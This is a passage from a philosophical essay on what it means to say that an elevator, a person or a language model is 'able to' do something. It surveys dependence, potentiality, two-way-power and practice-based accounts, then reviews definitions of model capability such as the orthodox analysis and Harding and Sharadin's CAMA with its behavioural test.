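If the second or third condition fails, the claim is neither true nor false. By dependence, Santorio means that S's features, together with the background, are enough to settle the matter one way or the other. He illustrates this with Ava, a skilled darts player, using variables that are 1 if something is so and 0 if it isn't. With K for her skill, I for her intention to throw, C for luck, B for favourable surroundings, T for a good throw and H for a hit, the equations are:

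T = min(I, max(K, C))

H = min(B, T)

A good throw requires intention (I) and either skill (K) or luck (C), and a hit (H) requires a good throw in favourable surroundings (B). Ava intends to throw and the air is still, so I and B are both 1. She is skilled, so K is also 1, and H is 1 whatever the value of C. Ben is a poor player, so his K is 0 and H equals C. Whether he hits the target depends on luck, and it is neither true nor false that he is able to hit it.

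The elevator fits the same pattern, with the strength of the cable in place of Ava's skill and the loading of the car in place of her intention. Santorio counts the intention among the background facts that trigger the ability, so the theory can include what people try to do without requiring that everything with an ability be capable of trying. The theory also applies to his example of an algorithm that "is able to approximate the solutions" of certain equations.

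Santorio gives three arguments against theories of ability that bring in agency. In one, Ben has a dart, and a magician has decided to guide it to the target as soon as it leaves Ben's hand. Ben can't miss, and he would hit the target if he threw, but it sounds wrong to say that he is able to hit it. Mandelkern and colleagues have a possible answer. They leave open whether "S is able to φ" requires a non-accidental link between S and the φ-ing, but they suspect that the sentence merely suggests one. If so, it is true but misleading to say that Ben is able to hit the target.

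Another argument concerns a baby strapped safely into a carrier. "The baby cannot fall" is true, but "The baby is not able to fall" is odd. On the agentive theories, the second sentence should be true, since nothing the baby does would make her fall. On Santorio's theory, it is neither true nor false, because whether she falls depends on the carrier and not on her. (*Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, a shorter paper by Santorio, has a weaker condition that would make the sentence true.) But Santorio also reports that some speakers accept the sentence if the baby is struggling to throw herself to the ground. This favours the theories he rejects, or at least suggests that people look for some kind of attempt when the subject is a person.

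His best argument comes from ordinary examples. Steel is able to withstand great pressure, and a person may be able to fall asleep quickly or fight off a virus. Some speakers find the sentence about steel jarring, but the examples about people sound natural, even though fighting off a virus isn't an action and nobody decides how to do it. So people have some abilities that they don't exercise by trying.

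The dependence theory has trouble with skills that don't always succeed. Suppose the basketball player Stephen Curry makes half of his shots from a difficult position. Mandelkern and colleagues think we can often truly say that he can make such a shot. But his features don't determine whether any particular shot goes in, so on Santorio's theory a claim about a single shot may be neither true nor false. Many language models raise the same problem, because the software picks partly at random among the tokens the model has scored. If a model answers a question correctly in six runs out of ten, its weights don't determine whether it will answer correctly in the next run.

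Santorio could treat the random element as part of the background, much as he does with a lottery that only people whose names begin with A may win. He suggests that speakers can accept that Ava is able to win it because they take the drawing of her ticket for granted. But if speakers can take a lucky draw for granted, we need a reason why they can't do the same when a model that produces random text happens to pass an exam. Mandelkern adds that a requirement of control doesn't fit our estimates of chance. He judges that Susie has a one in a thousand chance of being able to hit the bullseye, but anyone who thinks that ability requires control should say she has no chance, and anyone who ignores the requirement should say she is certain to be able to.

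Barbara Vetter also starts from the subject's own nature. On her view, as Kearl and Wallace describe it, abilities are one kind of *potentiality*, and so are dispositions such as the fragility of a glass. In outline:

S is able to φ if and only if S has a suitable potentiality to φ.

A pianist has a potentiality to play and an elevator has a potentiality to carry loads, so the general notion of potentiality doesn't require an agent. The word "suitable" needs explaining, though, because not every potentiality seems to be an ability. A statue on a ledge surely has a potentiality to fall, but "The statue is able to fall" sounds odd, and Susie presumably has some faint potentiality to hit the bullseye. If the suitable potentialities were only those that their owner can exercise at will, ability would require an agent after all. Vetter's view also takes potentiality as basic, whereas defenders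 of the conditional analysis hoped to explain ability in more familiar terms. Kearl and Wallace think this drawback may be acceptable, since every attempt to reduce ability to conditionals has failed so far.

### Two repairs for things that don't try

Someone who likes the conditional analysis could keep it and deal with machines separately. In his notes, Mandelkern describes two ways of doing this.

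The first defense is that someone other than the elevator does the trying. The claim about the elevator then means that enough normal people have an action available such that, if they tried it, the elevator would carry three thousand pounds. The action is presumably to load the car and press a button. Where nobody could plausibly play this role, the defender says that the sentence has only the circumstantial reading. Mandelkern's example is "This black hole is able to absorb that galaxy", since nobody can make the black hole do so.

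He supports the division with estimates of chance. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the cable will snap under a load of three thousand pounds, then the chance that the elevator is able to carry that load seems to be 70 per cent, which is the chance that it will hold if someone loads it. With the black hole, he thinks, we only ask how likely it is that there is some possibility of it absorbing the galaxy. So he treats the elevator sentence as an ability claim with a hidden agent and the black hole sentence as circumstantial.

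The estimate for the elevator is convincing, but it supports a conditional about loading and doesn't show that an agent has to do the loading. If a landslide tipped three thousand pounds of gravel into the car, the chance that the cable would hold would still be 70 per cent. The circumstantial reading is also hard to combine with the words "able to", which Santorio thinks always express ability. In an example from Kittle that fits neither half of the repair well, someone warns that an approaching asteroid is "easily able" to bring about a mass extinction. No human action is relevant, and the speaker seems to be describing what the asteroid would do, because of its mass, if it hit.

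For a language model, the hidden agent would be a user. The claim about the bar exam would then mean that enough normal people can get GPT-4 to pass it. This is close to a claim about what users are able to do with the model, which Harding and Sharadin keep separate from claims about the model itself. The objective reading also causes a problem, because it judges a user's options by all the facts, and one option is to type the correct answers into the prompt and ask the model to repeat them. A defender would have to explain why that action doesn't count. The reason will probably be that the answers then come from the user, which concerns what the model contributes rather than anyone's trying.

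The second repair takes trying out of the formula. Mandelkern attributes it to Charles Cross and also refers to work by David Boylan. It can be put like this:

S is able to φ if and only if S would φ under the appropriate test conditions.

Susie's test is trying to hit the bullseye, and the elevator's is being loaded with three thousand pounds. The formula applies to both agents and non-agents because trying is only one way to test something. Harding and Sharadin's analysis belongs to the same broad family.

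Mandelkern points out that the more general theory can explain anything the trying theory can, so no example could favour the trying theory over it. But he doubts that the added generality is worth the loss in predictive power. We can often tell what would happen if Susie tried to do something before we have decided whether she is able to do it. We can't tell what would happen under "the appropriate conditions", however, until someone says which conditions are appropriate, and a theorist might choose them to fit the verdict she already wants.

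In one of Kittle's examples, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty can do it only while listening to classical music. Memorising a pack of cards has no normal conditions that would settle which of them is able to do it. People also ask about abilities in conditions that are far from normal, as when an officer wants to know whether a bridge will be able to hold a company of soldiers marching in step. Kittle concludes that the speaker's intentions must help determine which conditions count.

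If he is right, the trying theory isn't much better, because someone who asks what Mary would do if she tried must still say what music is playing. For a language model, the drawback of generality seems acceptable as long as the speaker states the test before seeing the result. "The model is able to solve these problems when it has a calculator and ten minutes" is a definite prediction that doesn't mention trying.

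### "The model was able to solve it"

People who test models often report the results in the past tense, and there is an argument that the past tense reintroduces the idea of trying. "Was able to" has two uses. "At twenty, Rosa was able to swim across the lake" describes a standing ability, which she could have had without ever swimming across. "The door was stuck, but Rosa was able to open it" entails that she opened it, which linguists call an *actuality entailment*. English uses the same words for both, but some languages mark the difference on the verb, and Mandelkern and colleagues mention data from French, Hindi and Bengali.

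When "was able to" describes a single occasion, it seems to presuppose that the subject tried. "Rosa wasn't able to open the door" suggests that she tried and failed, and "Was Rosa able to open the door?" suggests that she tried. Both are odd if Rosa was asleep all evening. It is also odd to say that she was able to open the door if she leaned on it by accident and it gave way. Because the suggestion of trying remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question, it behaves like a presupposition. If a model has to be an intentional agent to try, then "The model was able to solve it" presupposes that the model is an intentional agent, even though "The model is able to solve it" doesn't.

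The argument is wrong about what the sentences presuppose. "The pump wasn't able to clear the cellar" suggests that the pump was running, but not that it had a purpose. The sentence would be odd if the pump had stood unplugged in the garage all night. The same is true when the subject is a person, since "Ben was able to fight off the virus" presupposes an infection but no effort on Ben's part. These sentences all seem to presuppose that something put the subject to the test. When a person faces a stuck door, the test is usually her attempt to open it, which is why the examples about Rosa suggest trying.

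On this view, someone who says "The model was able to solve it" takes for granted that the model was given the problem, and reports that the model solved it. It is less clear whether they also report an ability. Boylan holds that doing something in the past entails having been able to do it, though the same doesn't hold for the future. Santorio suspects that the actuality entailment is distorting our judgements here. Mandelkern notes that many people deny that Susie was able to hit the bullseye when a wild throw happened to land there.

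Even if Boylan is right, the sentence is about one occasion. Suppose a tester gives a model the same problem two hundred times and gets one correct solution. She may truthfully write that the model was able to solve it, but many readers will take her to mean that it is able to solve problems of that kind. She can prevent this by saying how many attempts it took.

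## The view that only agents have abilities in the full sense

A philosopher can accept that the sentence "The elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds" is true and still think that the elevator has nothing like Rosa's ability to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on abilities restricts them to agents. A glass is disposed to break when struck, and people can drink from it, but it has no abilities in this sense. The article presents this restriction as a decision about how to use the word, so the restriction needs an argument before it can count against a neutral theory. Some philosophers look for that argument in an agent's freedom to refrain, and others in the way agents acquire what they can do.

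### The power to refrain

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote about active powers in 1788. Kasirzadeh and McGeer (2023), in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, describe an active power as something an agent can do, which depends on her beliefs, desires and intentions, and a passive power as something a thing will undergo in suitable conditions. Salt has a passive power to dissolve. Water's power to dissolve salt fits neither description well, because water acts on the salt but has no intentions. Kasirzadeh and McGeer doubt that the distinction will impress anyone who regards the mind as a set of dispositions. Such a person can say that forming the right intention is part of what an able person is disposed to do.

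Aristotle held that whoever has the power to act also has the power not to. Alvarez (2013) bases an account of human agency on this idea in *Agency and Two-way Powers*. If a cook has eggs, a pan and the ability to make omelettes, it is up to her whether she makes one, so her power is *two-way*. Hearing is a *one-way* power, because if there is a loud bang nearby and her ears work, she will hear it.

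Following Anthony Kenny, Alvarez holds that someone has it in her power to act only if she has both the ability, which is internal to her, and the opportunity, which is external. If she has a two-way power, then at the same moment she has the ability and opportunity to act and the ability and opportunity not to. A two-way power can't be two one-way powers, because one-way powers operate whenever their conditions hold, and a cook with both would have to make an omelette and not make it.

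Steward, in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, also requires that an agent can act or not act at a given moment even if everything before that moment stays the same. Kim Frost has objected that two-way powers reduce to one-way powers. If acting and refraining are two forms of one thing, the power to do that thing is one-way, and if they aren't, the agent just has two one-way powers. Steward replies that a singer who stays silent isn't using her power to sing in a second way. The power is two-way because she can either use it or not when she has the chance.

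Randomness doesn't amount to a two-way power. A radium atom may emit a particle at noon even though nothing beforehand settled that it would. Steward once counted this as a two-way power. She now denies that the atom had a power to emit a particle at noon, because nothing about the atom or its surroundings explains why the particle came out then.

Language models also seem to lack two-way powers. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the same prompt should produce the same poem every time. If it picks partly at random, the model may write the poem on one run and decline on the next, but the random draw determines which happens, much as with radium. Steward would exclude models anyway, because she now thinks only living things, including many animals, have two-way powers.

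This is a case for a special kind of agency, and concluding that only agents have abilities takes a further step. Most people consider hearing an ability, and a fluent reader can't look at a large billboard without understanding it. Anyone who reserves "ability in the full sense" for two-way powers has to exclude both hearing and this kind of understanding. Anyone who accepts Steward's version also has to say that Rosa isn't able to swim in the full sense if earlier events determine everything we do.

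Alvarez doesn't rely on physics in this way, since she thinks two-way powers may be compatible with determinism. She argues that someone could have refrained even when it seems they couldn't have done anything else, as when a mother rushes into a burning house to save her children. The mother would have stayed outside if someone had told her that going in made the children more likely to die, and Alvarez says this shows she had the ability to stay out all along.

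A language model can pass a test of the same form. It writes a reference letter on request, but it might well have declined if the user had mentioned that the letter was for a fraud. Alvarez wouldn't accept that this gives the model a two-way power, because she rejects conditional definitions of such powers and requires a choice. But then, to deny that the model has one, she would have to show that it doesn't choose, and she couldn't do that by saying it is unable to refrain.

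Steward also argues that a doctor and a drug can both cure malaria but may not have the same power. The doctor examines the patient and decides what to prescribe, while the drug acts on the parasite. If Steward is right, two ability claims that differ only in their subject can describe different kinds of power. A defender of neutrality can agree and attribute the difference to the verb "cure", as with "deceive".

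### Abilities that take practice

Kasirzadeh and McGeer look for the difference in how agents acquire their abilities. They start from Gilbert Ryle's 1949 view that to be intelligent is to have a rich array of dispositions, and then divide dispositions by what it takes to have them.

Fragility, solubility and conductivity are *object-centred*. A glass is fragile simply because of its structure, whether or not it ever breaks. Sitting on command, tying shoelaces and playing chess are *agent-centred abilities*, which an agent gets by practice. Kasirzadeh and McGeer define practising as intentionally producing an approximation of the behaviour and then adjusting it in response to feedback.

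Agents, at least living ones, also need regular practice to keep their agent-centred abilities. A dog will gradually stop sitting on command if its master stops rewarding it, and people forget languages they don't speak. According to Kasirzadeh and McGeer, this is probably because the brain networks behind an ability need regular activation.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer follow Ryle in dividing these abilities into habits and skills. Reciting the alphabet is a habit. Practice keeps it stable, and the person reciting needn't pay attention. Mountaineering is a skill that practice continually revises, because a mountaineer has to deal with rock and weather she hasn't met before and learns from each climb.

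On this classification, programs that follow hand-written rules have only object-centred dispositions. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, transformed its users' sentences using rules its programmer wrote. A rule-based chess program that repeatedly loses to one strategy will keep losing to it.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer treat *reinforcement learning* differently. In this kind of training, a program acts, receives rewards or penalties, and becomes more likely to do whatever earned rewards. Their examples include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They credit such systems with agent-centred abilities because the systems have to work to acquire them, but they call these abilities "blended" because they differ from both human habits and human skills. Engineers can copy a trained system all at once, and it doesn't get rusty or tired. Simpler systems may fail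 in conditions that differ only slightly from their training, where a person would cope. More advanced systems adapt better, and Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether future ones could be responsible agents.

### A model whose weights no longer change

Kasirzadeh and McGeer mention language models only in passing. They list generating human-like text among the achievements of advanced reinforcement learning. They are apparently referring to OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, but it learned by predicting text, not from rewards. They don't discuss a language model whose weights are fixed after training, and their criteria give mixed results for it.

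Such a model got what it can do from feedback. It predicted the next token in an enormous number of passages, and the training program adjusted its weights to reduce the errors. In most recent models, a later stage of training also made highly rated answers more likely. This resembles practice, but practice by definition requires intentional attempts. Nothing in the training procedure establishes that a model makes any, and the same is true of AlphaGo. Kasirzadeh and McGeer therefore have to show that AlphaGo had intentions before they can credit it with agent-centred abilities, unless they drop the requirement. Without it, the definition requires only adjustment by feedback, which is not something only agents do.

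A language model's abilities don't weaken with disuse. If someone saves the weights and loads them ten years later, the model will be exactly as good at Latin as before. Kasirzadeh and McGeer say much the same about reinforcement learning systems, so the systems they count as agents lack one of the features they used to distinguish a dog's abilities from a glass's fragility.

The model adapts within a conversation. If a user says that her firm translates a certain term differently, the model will usually follow the correction, because it is part of the text the model is continuing. The next user will still get the old translation. Other software can store notes and add them to later prompts, but the weights stay the same until the developer resumes training. The model therefore fits Ryle's description of a skill, in which each performance is different because of earlier ones, within a single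 conversation, but over a year it is more like the chess program that keeps losing to the same strategy.

A follower of Kasirzadeh and McGeer could reasonably call the model's translating either a blended ability, because of its training and flexibility, or an object-centred disposition with an unusual history. Living creatures tend to meet all the criteria together, so the question doesn't come up for them.

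### Does origin make a difference in kind?

Kasirzadeh and McGeer concede that an ability could in principle arise without practice, since an exact physical duplicate of a pianist would be able to play as well as she does without ever having practised. They reply that this is misleading about abilities in living creatures, because those abilities fade with disuse. This is a fair point about pianists, but it makes the difference depend on how an ability is maintained instead of how it arose, and a trained model, like the glass, needs no upkeep.

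Companies routinely duplicate language models, though no one can duplicate a pianist. They copy the weights to many machines, and each copy can translate Latin if the original can, even though the copy never went through training itself.

A capacity can also depend on use without belonging to an agent. A river channel, for example, may silt up and lose its capacity to carry a flood after farmers divert the water. Kasirzadeh and McGeer would presumably answer that a river doesn't practise deliberately. That is true, but then deliberateness, rather than dependence on use, distinguishes an agent's abilities from the channel's capacity. They had introduced practice because they thought that appealing to beliefs, desires and intentions alone wouldn't persuade an opponent who regards all abilities as dispositions.

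Kadri Vihvelin opposes this view. In a 2004 passage that Kasirzadeh and McGeer quote, she wrote that our ability to choose for reasons consists of capacities "differing in complexity but not in kind from dispositions like fragility and solubility". She compares them to the capacities of thermostats, cars and computers. If she is right, a model could have abilities of the same kind as ours, however it got them.

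Some critics reject Vihvelin's dispositional account of abilities without trying to reserve abilities for agents. Vetter, for example, treats both abilities and dispositions as potentialities. She argues in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that the dispositional account fails for reasons unrelated to free will, the subject for which Vihvelin developed it. Rejecting the account therefore doesn't require holding that only agents have abilities.

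### Macaffee the cat

Millikan (2000), in *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, gives a better reason for separating abilities from dispositions. People are disposed to flatten the carpets they walk on, to attract mosquitoes and to slip on ice, but none of these is an ability. Millikan argues that we can't exclude them by counting only what people would succeed in doing if they tried.

Millikan's example is a cat called Macaffee, who has learned to get into his house by stretching up and scratching beside the door, where the people inside can see and hear him. After the family moves, Macaffee runs back to the old house, where the new owners dislike cats and wouldn't let him in. But they have just installed an automatic door, and its button is exactly where Macaffee scratches. On that first day he would get in if he tried, but only by luck, so Millikan denies that he knows how to let himself in.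 Conversely, a chef who has learned to make dodo stew still has that ability after the last dodo dies, although all his attempts will now fail.

On Millikan's account, an ability depends on what a mechanism is for. Natural selection determines this purpose for inborn abilities such as seeing, and learning determines it for the others, provided that the creature's learning mechanisms worked as evolution selected them to work. To find out whether someone still has a learned ability, we ask whether she would succeed in the conditions that accounted for her past successes. "Trying" means only that a mechanism designed to do something starts up and runs until it succeeds or fails, so a creature can try without intending anything.

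This puts Millikan between Vihvelin and those who require an agent in the intentional sense. She writes about living things, though, and applying her account to a language model stretches it somewhat, because engineers rather than evolution designed the way the model learns. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, note that she means her theory of concepts to be compatible with other accounts of what human abilities are for. One could therefore say that training gives a model's abilities their purpose. Training preserves whatever improved the model's predictions or scores, so the model's mechanisms exist because of past successes. The copies would inherit this history, since the company copied the weights because the trained model worked. A duplicate of a pianist that formed by chance would have no such history, and Millikan would have to say that the duplicate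 has no ability to play.

It is harder to say what a model's mechanisms are for. If its training rewarded only prediction, its ability may be to predict text, and translation may only be a means of doing that. Millikan allows new abilities to come from combining old ones, as when someone works out how to get to a town she has never visited. A defender could say the same of a model that passes an exam nobody trained it for. But Papineau and Shea point out that the account lets someone have an ability she couldn't exercise in any circumstances now possible, and this isn't always the kind of ability people are asking about. A law firm choosing a model, for example, would have little use for an ability the model couldn't exercise.

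Macaffee's case also shows what is wrong with a simple conditional analysis of what models can do. Suppose a model answers C to every question, and a careless examiner has made C the right answer throughout. The model would reliably get full marks, but nobody would conclude that it can do law. Harding and Sharadin say that "crudely" a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This short version doesn't exclude such luck. A longer version has to exclude it, but requiring agency wouldn't help, since Macaffee is an agent and still lacks the ability.

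### The word "able" or kinds of ability

For the most part, these philosophers aren't disagreeing about what "able" means. Millikan says her point about Macaffee isn't about what we would say of him, and she deliberately uses "ability" more strictly than ordinary speakers do. Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe their restricted use of "intelligent" as "proprietary". Steward wants to identify a real division among powers, which we can miss when we use the same word, such as "cure", for powers on both sides of it. All of them could accept "The model is able to translate Latin" as a true sentence of English.

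Their disagreement is about kinds of ability. Jewellers use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They are right to call either one jade, but someone who has to cut a stone may need to know which it is. Similarly, a neutral theory could be right about what people, dogs and models can do even if "ability" covers several kinds of thing. It would face a problem only if one kind were real ability and the others merely resembled it, and neither the power to refrain nor the need for practice establishes that.

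The differences between the kinds of ability still matter to anyone relying on one. If Rosa could speak Portuguese ten years ago, we should ask whether she has kept it up. For a model that could translate Portuguese ten years ago and whose weights haven't changed, it is more useful to ask how much today's texts differ from those it was trained on.

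## Defining a model's capability without assuming that it acts

An archivist who wants a language model to sort old letters by date needs to know how well it will do the job. She can find this out without settling whether the model acts, so there should be a definition of capability that doesn't settle it either. On the conditional analysis, a person is able to do something when she would succeed if she tried. One kind of definition drops the reference to trying and treats a capability as reliable success. Another keeps the conditional form but replaces trying with a condition that a non-agent could also meet. Harding and Sharadin reject a definition of the first kind and propose one of the second.

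Either kind requires the tester to make some choices. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A tester has to choose the vases, decide what counts as a right answer, and set the lighting and how long Kevin may look. For a model, the vases correspond to *queries*, such as a pair of numbers to add. The lighting corresponds to *background conditions*, which include the prompt that presents the query, the method of picking tokens and any tools. Kevin keeps his ability when someone dims the light, and a good definition should likewise allow that a model still has an ability it fails to show under a bad prompt.

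### Reliable success under some conditions

Harding and Sharadin call the first definition the *orthodox analysis*:

A language model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably does that task across the queries for it.

Under the orthodox analysis, a model can do a task if some suitable prompt gets it to do the task reliably. This is the possibility theory with a demand for reliability added, and people who work on machine learning may mostly have something like it in mind. For example, a model may fail at algebra problems when the prompt asks for a bare answer but solve most of them when the prompt asks for the working. Under this analysis, the model can solve them, because one suitable prompt is enough.

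Some recent definitions from machine learning are close to this but stricter about prompts. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, count a capability ψ as present in a model M when

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

Here q is a query and p a prompt, each drawn at random from a stated range, and m is the model's score for ψ on that query with that prompt. E is the average score, which must be significantly above a baseline τ. The score must also be robust to minor changes in the query and prompt.

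Averaging a model's performance over prompts can lead to a different conclusion from the orthodox analysis. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of a set of problems with one prompt and 10 per cent with each of nine others. Its average is 18 per cent, which may not clear the baseline, but on the orthodox analysis the one good prompt is enough. Balasubramanian and colleagues would call such a capability *latent*, meaning that it can be brought out without further training, either by prompting or by steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs. In one experiment, they took a pattern of activity associated with step-by-step reasoning from a larger model and added it to a smaller one. The smaller model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 8.0 to 20.1 per cent with no change to its weights.

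In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) define a capability as a model's "stable behavioral pattern under structured conditions" rather than its benchmark score. They group test questions by the information the model must use, the type of task, the operations that solve it and the form the answer must take. Then they look for patterns within each group.

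Li and colleagues describe a model that lost almost half of its score on a reasoning benchmark after further training. The training had left out the signal that teaches a model where to stop, so the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, and the scoring software marked such answers wrong. When they put the signal back, the score rose from 25.14 to 66.44. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have concluded that the model had become worse at reasoning. On the orthodox analysis, even the model that couldn't stop may have been able to solve the problems, because software that cut it off after its first answer would be another background condition.

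A definition of capability based on reliability needs a threshold. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, count a problem as feasible for a model if the model has at least a 0.125 chance of solving it on one attempt. At that threshold, eight attempts produce one correct solution on average, though the chance of getting at least one is only about 66 per cent. The threshold is meant to separate ability from "lucky guesses", and it probably does so for their own problems, which require exact calculations in unfamiliar algebraic systems. But in a multiple-choice exam with four options, a program that answers at random has a 0.25 chance of getting each question right, which is twice the threshold.

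The threshold also implies that a model may be able to do every step of a problem but not the whole problem. If it has a 0.3 chance of getting each of five independent steps right, it clears the threshold on each step, but its chance of getting all five right is only 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the chance for each step to 0.7, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to about 0.168. Wang and colleagues describe this as the emergence of a new capability. That description is open to dispute, but the dispute doesn't depend on whether the model is an agent. The other definitions don't depend on agency either, and would apply as easily to a coin-sorting machine as to a language model.

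### Right answers by coincidence

Harding and Sharadin object that a model may succeed reliably by coincidence. They ask us to imagine that UNIFORM, a model that picks every token at random, gets extremely lucky on a list of sums. Requiring reliability may seem to rule UNIFORM out, since it would do terribly on almost any such list, but a lucky run could meet that requirement.

Their background conditions include the *random seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, and fixing the seed would make the luck repeatable. Given enough seeds to choose from, one will make UNIFORM print the right answer to every sum on a particular list. If that seed is an acceptable background condition, UNIFORM will get full marks whenever someone runs the list. A defender of the orthodox analysis can answer that reliability includes success on new sums, where the lucky seed will almost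 certainly fail.

That reply doesn't help with another of their examples, in which someone types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The answer is correct, but the model seems only to have followed the instruction, and it would presumably have given the same answer to 24 + 34. If the instruction is instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model has about a one in eleven chance of answering 57.

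The orthodox analysis requires success across many queries, so a single prompt like this is not a counterexample. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any rule that turns queries into inputs, such as working out each sum first and then telling the model to output the result, whatever the question. With this strategy, a model that could only copy would get every sum right, including new ones. It would count as able to add under the orthodox analysis, even though whoever wrote the prompts did the adding.

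They also give two real examples of success for the wrong reason. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, owed much of its success on tests of whether one sentence follows from another to shortcuts, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. It did worse on new examples for which the shortcuts gave wrong answers. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so its score was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

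A defender of the orthodox analysis can handle both cases by testing the models on a wider range of queries. Harding and Sharadin themselves accept that if Kevin had a shortcut that gave the right answer for every vase, he would be able to detect forgeries by using it. The copying model is different because it succeeds on every query. The problem is with the prompts, which the orthodox analysis doesn't restrict.

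A prompt can help a model to different degrees, by containing the answer, a formula or half of the working, so banning prompts that contain the answer would not remove all the help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) instead measures the effect of the help. It defines a model's capability at a task as its probability of success under a given intervention. The tester may supply correct results for the steps the task depends on, false results, or none. Comparing the three resulting probabilities shows how much the tester contributed. But we still have to decide which of them to use when someone asks simply whether the model can do the task.

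### CAMA and its test

Harding and Sharadin deal with coincidence by adding a conditional to the orthodox analysis. They call the result the conditional analysis of model abilities, or CAMA:

A model M is able to φ if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following reliably holds across the queries for φ: if the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at φ-ing, then M succeeds at φ-ing.

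The model that copies its answers from the prompt is no longer a problem for the definition. The best explanation of its output is that it is repeating the number in the instruction, so its correct answers aren't evidence that it can add.

To find out what best explains an output, Harding and Sharadin propose changing the input and seeing what happens. A good explanation should predict what the model would have done if things had been different. Their *behavioural test* says that an output is directed at φ-ing if and only if it meets two conditions:

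- The model gives a different output when the tester changes the input in a way that is relevant to φ-ing.
- The model gives the same output when the tester changes the input in a way that is irrelevant to φ-ing.

Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" Replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, so a model that is adding should answer 58. Asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" is an irrelevant change, so the answer should stay at 57. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first condition. The model that picks a random number between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second, but it may pick 57 again by chance, so the tester should try several rewordings.

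"The same output" has to mean the same answer. A model that samples its words may write "57" on one run and "The answer is 57" on the next, and this shouldn't count as a change. The output also doesn't have to be correct, because a model, like a person, can make a mistake when adding.

The test is part of a five-step protocol for deciding whether a model is able to φ:

1. Settle what counts as φ-ing and write many queries for it.
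2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each of them.
3. Run the model on an input for each query.
4. Test whether each output is directed at φ-ing, using a test chosen and recorded in advance, and throw away the outputs that aren't.
5. If there is a set of background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the queries that remain, conclude that it is able to φ. If there is none, conclude that it is not.

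The negative conclusion in step 5 is less certain than the positive one, because CAMA requires only that some suitable set of conditions exist, and a tester who has tried several sets may have missed it.

Step 4 also exposes a problem with the definition. A pocket calculator never produces output directed at writing a sonnet, so it never tries and fails to write one. If the conditional in CAMA is a plain if-then statement, it is true of the calculator and sonnets because the "if" part is always false, and the calculator counts as able to write sonnets. The protocol avoids this result as long as "reliably succeeds" requires some successes. Setting a minimum number of attempts would help, but a tester could then reach no verdict on a model whose training had stopped it from ever trying.

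### A hundred sums

An invented example shows the difference step 4 can make. A school gives a model 100 sums. The model refuses 30 of them on the grounds that the pupil should do her own homework. It answers the other 70, 63 of them correctly. Its plain score is 63 per cent.

The refusals fail the behavioural test because they don't change when the numbers do. Suppose that all 70 answers pass it, including the seven wrong ones. The tester then discards the 30 refusals and scores the model on the 70 answers, of which 63, or 90 per cent, are right. If the school had decided beforehand that a model must get at least 85 per cent right to count as able to add, this model would qualify under CAMA but not on the plain score.

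Someone who prefers the orthodox analysis might reach the same verdict with a better prompt. They could do so if the model answered all 100 sums, 90 of them correctly, once the prompt said that a teacher was asking. CAMA makes it unnecessary to search for such a prompt, but treating 90 per cent as the model's score on the whole list means assuming that it would have done equally well on the 30 sums it refused. It might have refused the hardest ones. Its score on all 100 could have been anything from 63 to 93 per cent, depending on how many of those 30 it would have got right. Harding and Sharadin, aware of this risk, advise caution about claims based on a narrow range of queries and say that the evidence is better when the model tries more often.

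Separating attempts from successes also helps explain why different prompts work. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a few solved examples in the prompt can get a model to try the right task. Asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. In the school's test, solved examples might turn some of the 30 refusals into answers, and step-by-step reasoning might correct some of the seven wrong answers. A plain score would rise in both cases without showing which had happened.

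They also recommend comparing two models under the best conditions for each, rather than with the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one may hinder the other. Under the orthodox analysis, those conditions could include a prompt that gives one of the models the answers. CAMA excludes such a prompt because the model would be copying.

### Calculators and multipliers

A pocket calculator passes the behavioural test for adding. It shows 57 for 23 + 34 and 58 for 24 + 34, and it still shows 57 if someone enters 023 instead of 23. Passing therefore doesn't require beliefs or desires. It doesn't require goal-directedness either, if a goal-directed agent is one that finds another way to its goal when something blocks the first, because a calculator with a broken circuit won't look for another way to add.

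This supports the test's neutrality, but the two conditions are too weak by themselves. Suppose a model multiplies whenever it is asked to add. For "What is 23 + 34?" it answers 782. When the tester replaces 23 with 24, it answers 816, so it has responded to a relevant change. When the tester instead replaces the plus sign in the original question with the word "plus", it still answers 782, so it has ignored an irrelevant change. The model meets both conditions for adding even though it is multiplying, because the first condition requires the answer to change but doesn't specify how.

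The mistake does little harm if the model multiplies every time. The tester wrongly concludes that it tries to add and always fails, but she is right that she has found no ability to add. The mistake matters more when the model multiplies only some of the time. Suppose that in the school's test it had multiplied in the 30 cases instead of refusing. Under the two conditions, those answers would count as failed attempts to add, and the model would score 63 per cent. But since the model was multiplying, they weren't attempts to add, and it should score 90 per cent.

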